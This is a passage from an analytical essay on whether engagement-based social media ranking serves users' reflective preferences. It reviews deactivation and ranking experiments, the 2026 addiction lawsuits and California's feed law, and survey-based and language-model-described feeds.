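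It seems odd that people want money to leave a feed if they feel slightly better without it. Students surveyed by Bursztyn and colleagues asked for around $50 to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Defenders of feeds tend to cite these prices and critics tend to cite the well-being scores, but both findings can be right.

Both can be right about the same person. Suppose a woman gets $2 worth of useful and amusing things a day from Facebook, such as her choir's schedule and news of a cousin in Canada. She also loses half an hour of sleep to it, which she values at 50 cents. She would lose $1.50 a day by leaving, so she asks for $42 to stay off it for four weeks. While she is away, she sleeps and concentrates better. A well-being survey covers sleep, mood and concentration but not news of her cousin, so her score goes up even though she was right to ask for the $42.

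People may also ask for too much money to leave Facebook. They name their price while the habit is at full strength, and the experiment with payments suggests that they know it will fade but don't act on that knowledge. Part of the price compensates them for being left out while their friends stay. Averages can also hide differences between people, because those who ask for the most money may not be the ones who feel better after leaving. The well-being scores can be biased, since people know they have left Facebook and some will report the improvement they expected.

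Deactivation can't measure overuse, because it takes away the ten minutes a person values along with the hour she regrets. Someone can use a service far more than she wants to and still be much better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues make the same point by estimating the loss from overuse in dollars. The first unwanted minute is worth almost as much as the alternative, and the last is worth less by $1.09 an hour, so the average loss is about half that rate. For 24.3 unwanted minutes a day, the loss is 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks.

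For 254 million American users, that loss comes to about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. This comparison makes the platforms look better than they should, because such estimates usually include the same compensation for being left out. The loss figure leaves out any harm or benefit that builds up over years. But the unwanted minutes are, almost by definition, the ones people care least about, so the fact that a third of the time is unwanted doesn't mean that a third of the value is lost.

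### What "addiction" claims

Whether this is addiction depends on which of three things the word means. It can mean that feeds are habit-forming, so that using them today makes people want them more tomorrow. The slow fading of the payment's effect suggests that they are, though jogging can be habit-forming in the same way. Addiction can also mean a failure of self-control, in which people use feeds more than they would have chosen in advance. The limits are evidence of this. Finally, it can mean a clinical disorder. A person can have both a habit and weak self-control without having such a disorder.

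Allcott and colleagues define addiction as the combination of habit formation and self-control problems, which makes it measurable. By that definition, their conclusion that many people are addicted to social media follows from the data. But the definition has no threshold for harm, so it would also cover someone who eats two more biscuits than they meant to and finds them harder to resist the following week.

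The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction, in which people have difficulty controlling their behavior and persist despite harmful consequences. It doesn't list social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define it. The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder. The 2026 brief argues that the psychiatric features of gambling disorder closely match the economic ones. The match is good on loss of control. It is poor on harm, because most participants thought their phones made their lives better and only 19 percent thought their phones made their lives worse.

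The experiment included a questionnaire adapted from two psychological scales of problem phone and Facebook use. 84 percent of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41 percent had at least one more severe sign, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. A test that 84 percent of people meet is too broad to identify a disorder. The most common sign, reported by over 70 percent, was checking the phone immediately on waking, and many people use their phone as an alarm clock. The severe signs deserve more attention. On average, 11 percent of participants said they experienced each one often or always.

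*Another social media 'addiction' trial starts today* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls the addiction claims against Meta weak but dangerous, because lawyers could use the same strategy against fast food or religious groups. This is a good objection to arguments based only on habit, but it has less force against a test the brief proposes for particular features. Under that test, a feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. Church would easily pass as engaging for people who plan to attend more often. Fast food might not, since unhealthy eating is also among the things people most often say they do too much of. Nobody has yet run this test across the main features of a feed, and the brief calls for research on it.

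### The courts in 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields companies from responsibility for what their users post. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the verdict held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial, and both companies appealed in July.

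A second Los Angeles trial ended before it had a jury. Meta settled first (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap followed on 2 November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). In August, a federal appeals court let about 2,400 addiction suits proceed without ruling on Section 230 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, settling claims by 47 states and ending a trial already under way (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

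A New Mexico judge went furthest in setting rules for how people may use a feed. In August he fined Meta $567 million, on top of the $375 million a jury had imposed in March, and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, reasoning that rivals use them too and that restricting only Meta would harm it. The order sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal. The limit works out to three hours a day, while adults in the 2020 experiment averaged about two and a half hours across all six apps, so it would mainly affect heavy users.

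Unless a parent consents, California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behavior and sets a default limit of one hour a day. On 5 August a federal judge refused to block the law's main provisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, quotes the judge's view that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" and so isn't the company's speech. The judge turned the companies down a second time, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In September, Google, Meta and TikTok pressed an appeals court to stop enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

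The Los Angeles jury found that careless design had contributed to one person's injuries, which doesn't prove that feeds work against what people want on reflection. Someone can love his motorcycle, even on reflection, and still win damages for faulty brakes. Conversely, someone who uses a feed for 48 minutes a day more than she planned has a real complaint about the lost time, but probably no injury that a court would compensate. Settlements are even weaker evidence. Meta had gone into the states' trial facing a demand for $1.4 trillion, and a company in that position has reason to settle whatever it believes about its product.

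These cases also concern children, whose wants carry less legal weight. According to the 2026 brief, adolescents may not yet have well-formed long-run preferences about social media, so there may be no settled reflective preference for a feed to violate. The usual argument for protecting them is that feeds harm them, rather than that feeds lead them to act against their own better judgment.

The California judge's comparison of a feed to a mirror is odd for a law against addictive feeds, because a feed that only reflected people's interests would be easy to defend. But the feed also depends on the weights that the company chooses, so the word "perceived" in the judge's sentence is important.

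### Minutes and posts

Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what people were looking at. The experiment counts a woman as having a problem if she wishes she had spent 20 minutes on Facebook instead of an hour, even if she has no complaint about any post she saw. It counts no problem for a woman who keeps to her 20 minutes but spends them on a quarrel between strangers that she would rather have missed, although a critic of ranking would worry more about this second case.

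It is also unclear what caused the extra minutes. Notifications, autoplay, messages from friends and boredom can keep a person on her phone, and deactivating an account removes nearly all of these along with the ranking. Participants set limits that would have cut their use of web browsers by 10 minutes a day, a larger cut than for YouTube or Instagram. Some of that browsing was presumably on social media sites, but a browser doesn't rank anything itself. To find out how much of the extra time comes from ranking, researchers have to change the order of the posts and nothing else.

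## Is the ranking responsible?

To test the effect of ranking by engagement, researchers have asked people about individual posts from differently ordered feeds and have changed people's whole feeds for months.

### Ten ranked tweets against ten recent ones

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two feeds at the same moment from each of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of the user's ranked feed while covering the page so the user couldn't read them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had published their hypotheses and main analysis plan in advance.

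| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Anxiety the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
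| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium, so the effect on anger is substantial. Readers' politics might affect their judgment of who sounds angry, but GPT-4 gave similar results when the researchers asked it the same questions about the tweets.

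The researchers had expected ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less upset, because companies test their rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness and sadness. The ranked feed was not necessarily more abusive, since chronological tweets were slightly more likely to be insulting or close to breaking the rules in Twitter's own long-running comparison, described earlier. A ranking can filter out abuse and still favor anger, because a tweet can be furious about a tax bill without breaking any rules.

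Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, though the paper's abstract mentions only the lower rating for political tweets. They could answer yes, no or indifferent. If these count as 1, −1 and 0, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the standard deviation can't exceed 1. The overall gain of 0.06 standard deviations is then equivalent to at most six tweets in a hundred moving up one step, for example from "indifferent" to "yes". The drop for political tweets is equivalent to at most 18 in a hundred moving down one step.

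Both results can be true if the ranking does better with non-political tweets. If a quarter of the tweets in each feed are political and the two ratings are on the same scale, the other tweets must have scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed. For example, a user who follows both gardeners and senators may get better gardening tweets from the ranking but worse political ones.

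Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking doesn't cater to users' stated preferences. The evidence supports this for political tweets. For tweets in general, the ranking matched those preferences slightly better than chronological order did, but the improvement is small for a system that has a long record of each user's behavior and a huge supply of tweets to choose from. The chronological feed uses only whom the user follows and when each tweet was posted.

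A small change in how people feel about each tweet can greatly change how many they read. This could explain why Twitter's chronological group saw 38 percent fewer tweets a day even though the difference in ratings was tiny. Milli and colleagues cite a study in which users saw an average of 30 tweets per session. If the chance of continuing is the same after every tweet, it must be about 96.7 percent. Lowering it to 94.6 percent cuts the average session to 18.6 tweets, which is 38 percent fewer. Because slightly better tweets would have the same effect, the difference in use isn't enough for defenders of ranking to infer that people want the ranked feed much more, or for critics to infer that impulse must explain it.

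The audit has several limits. Its participants came from an online site for paid tasks and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They considered each tweet in turn, whereas people scrolling skip most of what they see, and answering 20 sets of questions may have tired them. Twitter's formula has changed a great deal since then. The ranked feed also included tweets from accounts that users didn't follow, so the comparison tests Twitter's choice of tweets as well as their order.

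Past rankings had also affected the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. This probably made the two feeds more alike and the measured differences smaller. Finally, the rating is a stated preference about a single tweet, and a user who says yes to it may still regret spending an evening reading 200 similar ones.

### What an algorithm learns from quick behavior

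If engagement-based ranking serves the impulsive self, an algorithm trained on quick, automatic behavior should misjudge people more than one trained on careful choices. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this on prejudice, because people tend to favor their own group more when they decide in a hurry.

In their model, a post from someone in the user's own group attracts the user in proportion to its real value, *u*. For a post from another group, that pull is reduced to *u* × (1 − *b*), where *b* is a bias that grows when people act quickly. Suppose a post from a friend of another race is worth 10 to a user and a post from a friend of the same race is worth 8. If *b* is 0.1, the first post has a pull of 9 and the user favors it. If *b* is 0.3, its pull falls to 7, below the other post's 8, and he favors that one. An algorithm that uses only his clicks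 will then rank the less valuable post higher, although he never decided to prefer it.

The researchers compared two Facebook features. News Feed learns partly from how people react to posts as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from whom people add, a choice users say they think about more carefully. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens, and interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed. Participants rated the posts made by people on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see", and the interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. For 436 of the participants, the interviewers also went through the first 60 friend suggestions.

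News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by others that the user wanted to see just as much. For friend suggestions, the researchers found no clear difference and could rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places. Among 200 users in India, News Feed favored posts by people of the user's own religion by 1.11 places. The researchers found no clear bias in friend suggestions for this group, but with the smaller sample they could not rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

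Posts from people of the user's own race had an advantage of one place in 60, which is small. But posts in the second-lowest quarter of a user's ratings had only about the same advantage over posts in the lowest quarter. The order of those 60 posts was therefore only weakly related to what people said they wanted to see, though Facebook may already have used most of what it knew about the user to choose the 60.

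For 104 of the users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had liked, reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7 percent of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9 percent of the ten they had last interacted with. On this measure, News Feed was about two-fifths of the way from users' stated preferences to their behavior. But the order of the feed also affects what people react to, so their behavior isn't independent evidence of their tastes.

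The two Facebook features differ in more than how carefully people use them. News Feed ranks posts by existing friends, while friend suggestions rank people who aren't friends yet. For the suggestions, the researchers also asked users how familiar each person was rather than how much they wanted to add them. People usually know more members of their own group, so adjusting for familiarity may have hidden some bias.

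A laboratory experiment better isolates the effect of haste. The researchers asked 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested their race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a calm timer, while others had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points when they had plenty of time and 3.1 points when they were hurried. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked such films 2.7 places higher, and one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

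In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the algorithm trained on hurried choices again showed more bias than the one trained on unhurried choices (3.3 places against 1.9). But the men's own choices showed no clear bias, hurried or not, and no sign that haste increased it. The researchers suggest that algorithms average out noise and so reveal a bias too faint to detect in the choices themselves. This can happen, but the second experiment is still weak evidence that haste caused the difference.

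In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues cite the Facebook result to argue that designers wrongly treat behavior as a guide to what people would rationally prefer. The result supports the idea that engagement-based ranking can pick up tendencies users don't endorse, but it doesn't show that most of what a feed learns is of this kind. Some favoritism may also be deliberate. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ordered by users' own answers, it contained fewer tweets from the users' political opponents than the engagement-ranked feed did.

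### Three months in chronological order

In the fall of 2020, Meta and a team of outside academics gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that these users spent much less time on both services, but their political attitudes didn't clearly change. Meta had no right to suppress the results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, who called the studies rigorous but objected that Meta had set the agenda.

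The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants whose feeds stayed ranked spent 73 percent more time on the service than the average American user, and those with chronological feeds spent 37 percent more. Chronological order therefore cut time spent by about 21 percent (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer's primer gives the drop as 73 percent, but that figure compares the ranked group with the average user.

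For someone who spends an hour a day on Facebook, a 21 percent drop leaves about 47 minutes, so most of the time these people spent there didn't depend on ranking. Ranking still mattered more than reshared posts did. In a companion trial, removing all reshared posts from the feed cut time by only about 5 percent.

Munger, in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, takes the drop in time spent as evidence that the chronological feed was a worse experience. That may be right, but it assumes that people spend more time on things because they are better, which is the point in dispute. Some of the lost time went to other services. Over the whole study, users spent about 2.2 extra hours on TikTok and 5.6 extra hours on YouTube. Because both rank by predicted engagement, the trial didn't compare using ranked feeds with using none.

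In Facebook's chronological feed, uncivil posts, normally about 3.2 percent of the feed, fell by 43 percent. Facebook's ranking therefore seems to have favored hostility, as the Twitter audit found of Twitter's. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69 percent, from 2.6 percent of the feed to about 4.4 percent, and political posts rose by 15 percent.

The researchers found no clear change in political knowledge or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Another companion trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts by politically like-minded sources from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of the feed and again found no measurable effects on attitudes.

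"No clear change" here means no change larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. In a separate analysis of the Meta trials, Cunningham (2023) notes that affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over about 40 years. That is just under 0.03 a year, so the trial could have missed an effect that matched a year of the national trend in about six weeks, the average delay before the surveys.

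Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such a trial measures. He still doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization, because the rise began long before social media existed and was fastest among the Americans least likely to be online.

Political attitudes are also a poor measure of satisfaction. Someone can enjoy a feed that makes them despise the other party, and still endorse it on reflection. The trial's political results matter here mainly because they show that changing the ranking may do little to alter people's general outlook, even when it clearly alters what they see and how long they stay.

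### Six months with a different ranking

Chronological order is a crude alternative, so Stray and colleagues' Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested rankings that experts had designed to improve public debate. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election, and the results appeared in 2026. Each of the 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. When a page loaded, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, which rearranged, removed or added some before the user saw them. A control group kept the companies' own rankings but had the same half-second delay as the other participants.

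One version ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and a second also ranked posts with insults or moral outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the two parties. A fourth used posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

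Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five versions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it normally widens in two and a half years. People felt warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own.

Besides the small changes in use described earlier, people reported slightly worse recent experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, which they measured by asking how often people felt cheerful, calm, active and rested and found their days interesting.

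Adding news reduced polarization the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also worsened people's experiences the most, by 0.068. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the added posts may have displaced things people liked. The version that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced polarization almost as much, by 0.042, without clearly worsening people's experiences. A company that wanted a calmer feed might start with that version, though even it didn't clearly make users happier with the service.

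Nobody designed these five replacements to feel better to users. Four were meant to reduce polarization and the fifth to inform people, so they test what is good for public life more than what users want on reflection. We might still expect some of them to feel better if engagement-based ranking gave people a feed far from what they want, but a feed that showed each person more of what they were glad to have seen might have done better.

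The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. If a typical participant did 40 percent of their scrolling on a desktop and effects grow in proportion to exposure, changing the whole feed would reduce polarization by about 0.07 standard deviations but also worsen people's experiences by about 0.1. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though those who dropped out didn't differ clearly from those who stayed.

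Stray and colleagues cite two other trials on X that also found small effects or none. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility lower in people's feeds for ten days, which narrowed the same gap in warmth by 2.1 points. In a 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues, switching people between ranked and chronological feeds had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but didn't change affective polarization.

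### Why single posts and long trials give different answers

The Twitter audit found that ranked tweets immediately made people feel worse about their political opponents, while months of a different feed changed people's general feelings very little or not at all. Both findings can be right, partly because immediate reactions differ from general feelings. A Democrat who has just read an insulting tweet from a Republican may think worse of Republicans for ten minutes. When he later answers a survey about Republicans in general, he may also be thinking of those he knows, such as his brother-in-law.

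Changing a feed also changes less of what a person sees and hears than it seems to. In the Meta trial, Facebook users with a chronological feed saw about 1.4 fewer uncivil posts per 100 than users with the ranked feed. Cunningham guesses from survey data that social media supplies around a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news. The trial didn't change the rest, which includes cable television and talk radio.

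Like the companies' own comparisons, the Meta trial tested a full ranking formula that combined engagement predictions with quality terms. Cunningham notes that Facebook had sharply reduced partisan content before the trial began. Chronological order removed these protections along with the engagement predictions. The harm from more untrustworthy posts may have offset the benefit of fewer insults, so the trial provides little evidence about how Facebook's feed would affect people if it ranked by engagement alone.

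The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect on creators, which trials of this kind mostly miss. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta trial has this limitation too. Users in its chronological group also saw posts that their friends had found in ranked feeds and reshared, which made the two groups more alike.

The missing effects could make the harm from ranking much larger than the trials suggest. They could also include benefits, since ranking helps a good but unknown woodworker find an audience and gives him a reason to keep making videos. To measure these effects, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole country or platform, and then they would have no comparable group of users whose ranking stayed the same.

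### How large is the effect on satisfaction?

No experiment described here directly measured whether people are glad of their feed once they have thought about it. The closest measures all show small effects. Twitter users wanted to see the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological ones, and the replacement rankings made people's experiences 0.04 standard deviations worse on average. Even leaving Facebook or Instagram for several weeks raised well-being by less than 0.1 standard deviations in the experiments described earlier.

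A better ranking could have a larger effect than leaving, because leaving also removes the posts people value. But this result makes a large average effect from ranking alone less likely.

Engagement-based ranking, as large companies practice it, probably changes the average user's reflective satisfaction by less than 0.1 standard deviations compared with chronological order, and the evidence doesn't settle whether that change is an improvement. For political posts, ranking probably lowers satisfaction by roughly the 0.18 standard deviations that Milli and colleagues found. Neither figure includes ranking's effect on the supply of posts.

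Critics who say that ranking makes feeds much worse for the people who use them have no experiments that show it. Defenders still have to explain why ranking raises use by a fifth or more but barely raises how much people say they want what they see.

An average near zero can also hide serious harm to some people. If one user in eight loses 0.4 standard deviations because of ranking and the other seven each gain 0.06, the average is almost zero. The phone experiment described earlier found large differences between people in overuse.

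It is also unclear how much of the overuse comes from ranking. A chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth, but the lost time may have been time people valued, time they regretted, or some of each. Researchers could find out by giving a random half of users a chronological feed and then offering everyone the time limits from the phone experiment. If ranking causes much of the overuse, people with chronological feeds should want to cut back less. If they set limits that cut their use as much as those set by people with ranked feeds, the cause is more likely to be the phone, their friends or the posts.

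## Can what people say replace what they do as the target?

Much of the evidence against engagement-based ranking comes from asking people about their feeds. If their answers can reveal a fault in a ranking, a company could also use them in the ranking formula. The obstacle is that there are few answers. Someone may scroll past 200 posts in an evening and answer one question a month, so the company has to estimate what people would say about all the other posts, and it usually does this from their behavior.

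### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Facebook uses survey answers to help rank videos in Reels, its short-video feed. Each day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the user has just watched: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), engineers adjust the answers because some kinds of people respond less than others, and reduce the five-point scale to a yes or no. They then train a small model to predict the answer for any viewer and any video. The prediction is added to the ranking formula as one more term, which modestly boosts videos the viewer would probably call a good match and pushes poor matches down.

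When the new model labeled a video a match for viewers' interests, they agreed 63.2 percent of the time, compared with 48.3 percent for the simpler rules Facebook had used before. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.8 percent, total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and retention improved. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, although several companies at their workshop had privately seen signs of it.

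So a company can ask people what they want without losing engagement. But what people say and what they do are closely related targets here, because the small model's inputs are Facebook's existing predictions of what a viewer will do. For the great majority of viewers, who never saw the question, the model estimates their answers by weighing those predictions in a new way. If a woman watches home-renovation videos only because they make her angry at her landlord, the model will predict that she would answer like other people with similar viewing habits, most of whom probably like renovations.

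The predictions are also weak. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, the post with the higher prediction gets the better real answer in only about 56 percent of random pairs. A weak signal can still be useful to a feed that picks a few posts out of thousands. If the system showed only the 1 percent of posts with the highest predictions, users would rate them about half a standard deviation above the average candidate. The real gain will be smaller, since the formula also serves other goals. Several companies found that the same model performed differently across subjects, such as cats and politics.

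One clear advantage of surveys over clicks is that a company can survey a random sample of users. A small share of users accounts for most engagement, so a formula trained on engagement mostly reflects their behavior.

### Using one trusted signal to interpret the rest

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, estimated how much users value an item without using a survey. They treated that value as a hidden quantity and used one signal they trusted, which they call an anchor, to work out how the other signals relate to it. They tested this on Twitter's personalized notifications, using three days of data from millions of users. The anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that anyone who pressed it had not valued the notification.

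An example with invented numbers shows how the method uses this button to infer what a reply means. Suppose people click 10 percent of the notifications that Twitter sends at random and 20 percent of those that its algorithm picks. The researchers assumed that people value none of the random notifications and half of the picked ones. People therefore click 10 percent of the notifications they don't value, and they must click 30 percent of those they do value for the picked ones to average 20 percent. Three out of four clicks on picked notifications are therefore on ones the user valued.

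Now suppose that 1 percent of the people who click then press "See less often". They all belong to the quarter who didn't value the notification, so 4 percent of that quarter press the button. If only 0.2 percent of the people who click and also reply press it, then about 5 percent of those who reply (0.2 ÷ 4) didn't value the notification and 95 percent did. A reply is thus better evidence of value than a click alone. The 5 percent estimate also assumes that dissatisfied users are equally likely to press the button whether or not they reply.

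The real estimates depended heavily on one detail of the model.

| What the user did | Estimated chance that the user valued the notification | Same estimate in an earlier version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Replied | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.95 | 0.25 |

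The earlier version ignored that people usually open a notification before deciding they want fewer like it. Presses of the button therefore tend to follow clicks, which made clicking look like a sign of displeasure. Once the researchers allowed for this, the estimate for staying 12 seconds rose from 0.25 to 0.95. They preferred the later version partly because its results matched their expectations, such as that a click should raise the estimate above its starting point of 0.5. This check is sensible, but it means the designers' beliefs about clicks influenced how they interpreted them.

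The method can capture distinctions that a fixed weight would miss. When a user spent a long time on Twitter after a notification, the estimate was 0.91 if the notification had brought them into the app and 0.64 if they were already there. Engineers can also rerun the model as habits change. For example, after Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one was presumably weaker evidence of what a user wanted.

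In this model, "value" means roughly that the user wouldn't ask for less of the same, which is a low standard. The man who watches kitchen accidents until half past midnight never presses "See less often", so the method would count his clips as valued. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that designers decide what "value" means when they choose the anchor. They warn against using Twitter's "favorite" button, because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. They suggest checking the estimates against survey answers and against whether users complain or leave, but they tested only whether the estimates made sense relative to one another.

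### Watching who comes back

A company can also look for value in behavior other than time spent. In their report on the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues mention a "System 2 recommender system" by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), which infers value from when users return to a service. The reasoning is that useful content keeps bringing people back after an impulse would have faded. Suppose people spend equally long watching videos of street fights and videos about bicycle repair. If the fights bring viewers back only that evening, but the repair videos still bring them back three weeks later, the system rates the repair videos as more valuable.

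Tracking whether people keep coming back should distinguish satisfaction from a passing impulse better than counting minutes does. It works less well for distinguishing satisfaction from habit or a fear of missing out, because both can also bring people back for years.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta combined the two approaches in *Retentive Relevance* by asking people whether they would return. They compared three questions about recommended videos: whether the video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth the user's time, and how likely the user was to come back for more posts like it. Each question received between 59,000 and 76,000 answers from 18 countries. Answers to the last question were the best predictor of whether people returned the next day, better than likes or other engagement. Adding a prediction of those answers to the ranking raised both engagement and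 retention in a 14-day test.

The paper presents this as a measure of long-term value, but a satisfied user and a compulsive one may both return the next day. The question doesn't distinguish them either, because a woman who has tried to quit three times this year and expects to fail again can truthfully answer "very likely".

A company that tries several survey questions and keeps the one that best predicts whether users return gets a better forecast of behavior. But it can no longer use the answers as an independent check on whether behavior is a good guide to what people want.

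### Feeds that people describe in words

With language models, people can now describe the whole feed they want instead of judging each post. In *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), a user of the social network Bluesky describes a feed in a few sentences, and a language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of rules for what to include or leave out. The model then scores candidate posts against the rules, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity should count. The user can edit all of this later.

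Fifteen people built 36 feeds with Bonsai over several weeks. One wanted sources on video game development but not on games in general, and another wanted posts without "outrage-farming content". Several were relieved that their actions no longer changed what they would see next. In an ordinary feed, replying to an annoying post counts as a signal to show more like it, so people who understand the algorithm have to watch what they click.

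The effort of building a feed put some participants off. Four spent considerable effort on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five made few changes after the first version. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either stopped using it or started again with a different one. The participants had volunteered to try a feed-building tool, so ordinary users would probably be less patient.

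People also leave out a lot when they describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed, then randomly assigned them to improve the description either by answering a language model's questions or by writing a new one with similar written guidance. The questions exposed large gaps. For example, one person had asked for news of "my community" without saying that it was in northeast Ohio.

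Of the people the language model interviewed, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed to their first one and 29 percent preferred the first. Written guidance made little difference, with 33 percent preferring the new feed and 28 percent the old. After the interview, people still didn't want 22 percent of the posts they got, down from 28 percent before. Some found the new feed too narrow, and one called it "extremely repetitive".

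The interview also seems to have changed the participants. They gave lower ratings than the other group did, even to posts from the feeds they had described beforehand. They may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or thinking about it may have made them harder to please. Either way, the system recorded a preference they could not have stated before the interview.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people customize their feeds by values instead of topics. A language model labeled posts from each person's own X feed for 19 values, such as caring, achievement and pleasure, and the system reordered the posts to favor the values that person had picked. In a test, 141 people saw this feed next to X's own, with neither feed labeled. They correctly identified the one that favored a given value 76.1 percent of the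 time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the values with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6 percent of the time, but those who moved more than one recognized it only 61.5 percent of the time. This is discouraging because most people care about more than one thing, and if they can hardly tell whether a feed follows their instructions, they can't easily correct it when it doesn't.

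People can also recognize a feed that reflects their values without wanting to use it. Someone who values humility may not want to read posts about it. The interview study did measure what people wanted, but it compared their new feed with one they had described themselves. Neither experiment tested whether people would choose such a feed over an engagement-ranked one and still be using it a month later.

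### Does matching ideals leave people better off?

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested this with news articles. They first showed 898 people 52 posts linking to articles and asked how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models of both preferences. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read or save 42 of the articles, and the models then predicted their ratings of the other ten. Some participants got the article with the highest predicted "actual" rating, some the one with the highest "ideal" rating, and the rest a random one.

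The models often picked the same article for both purposes. The main comparison therefore covers the 2,504 people for whom the two picks differed.

| | Article matched to "actual" preference | Article matched to "ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
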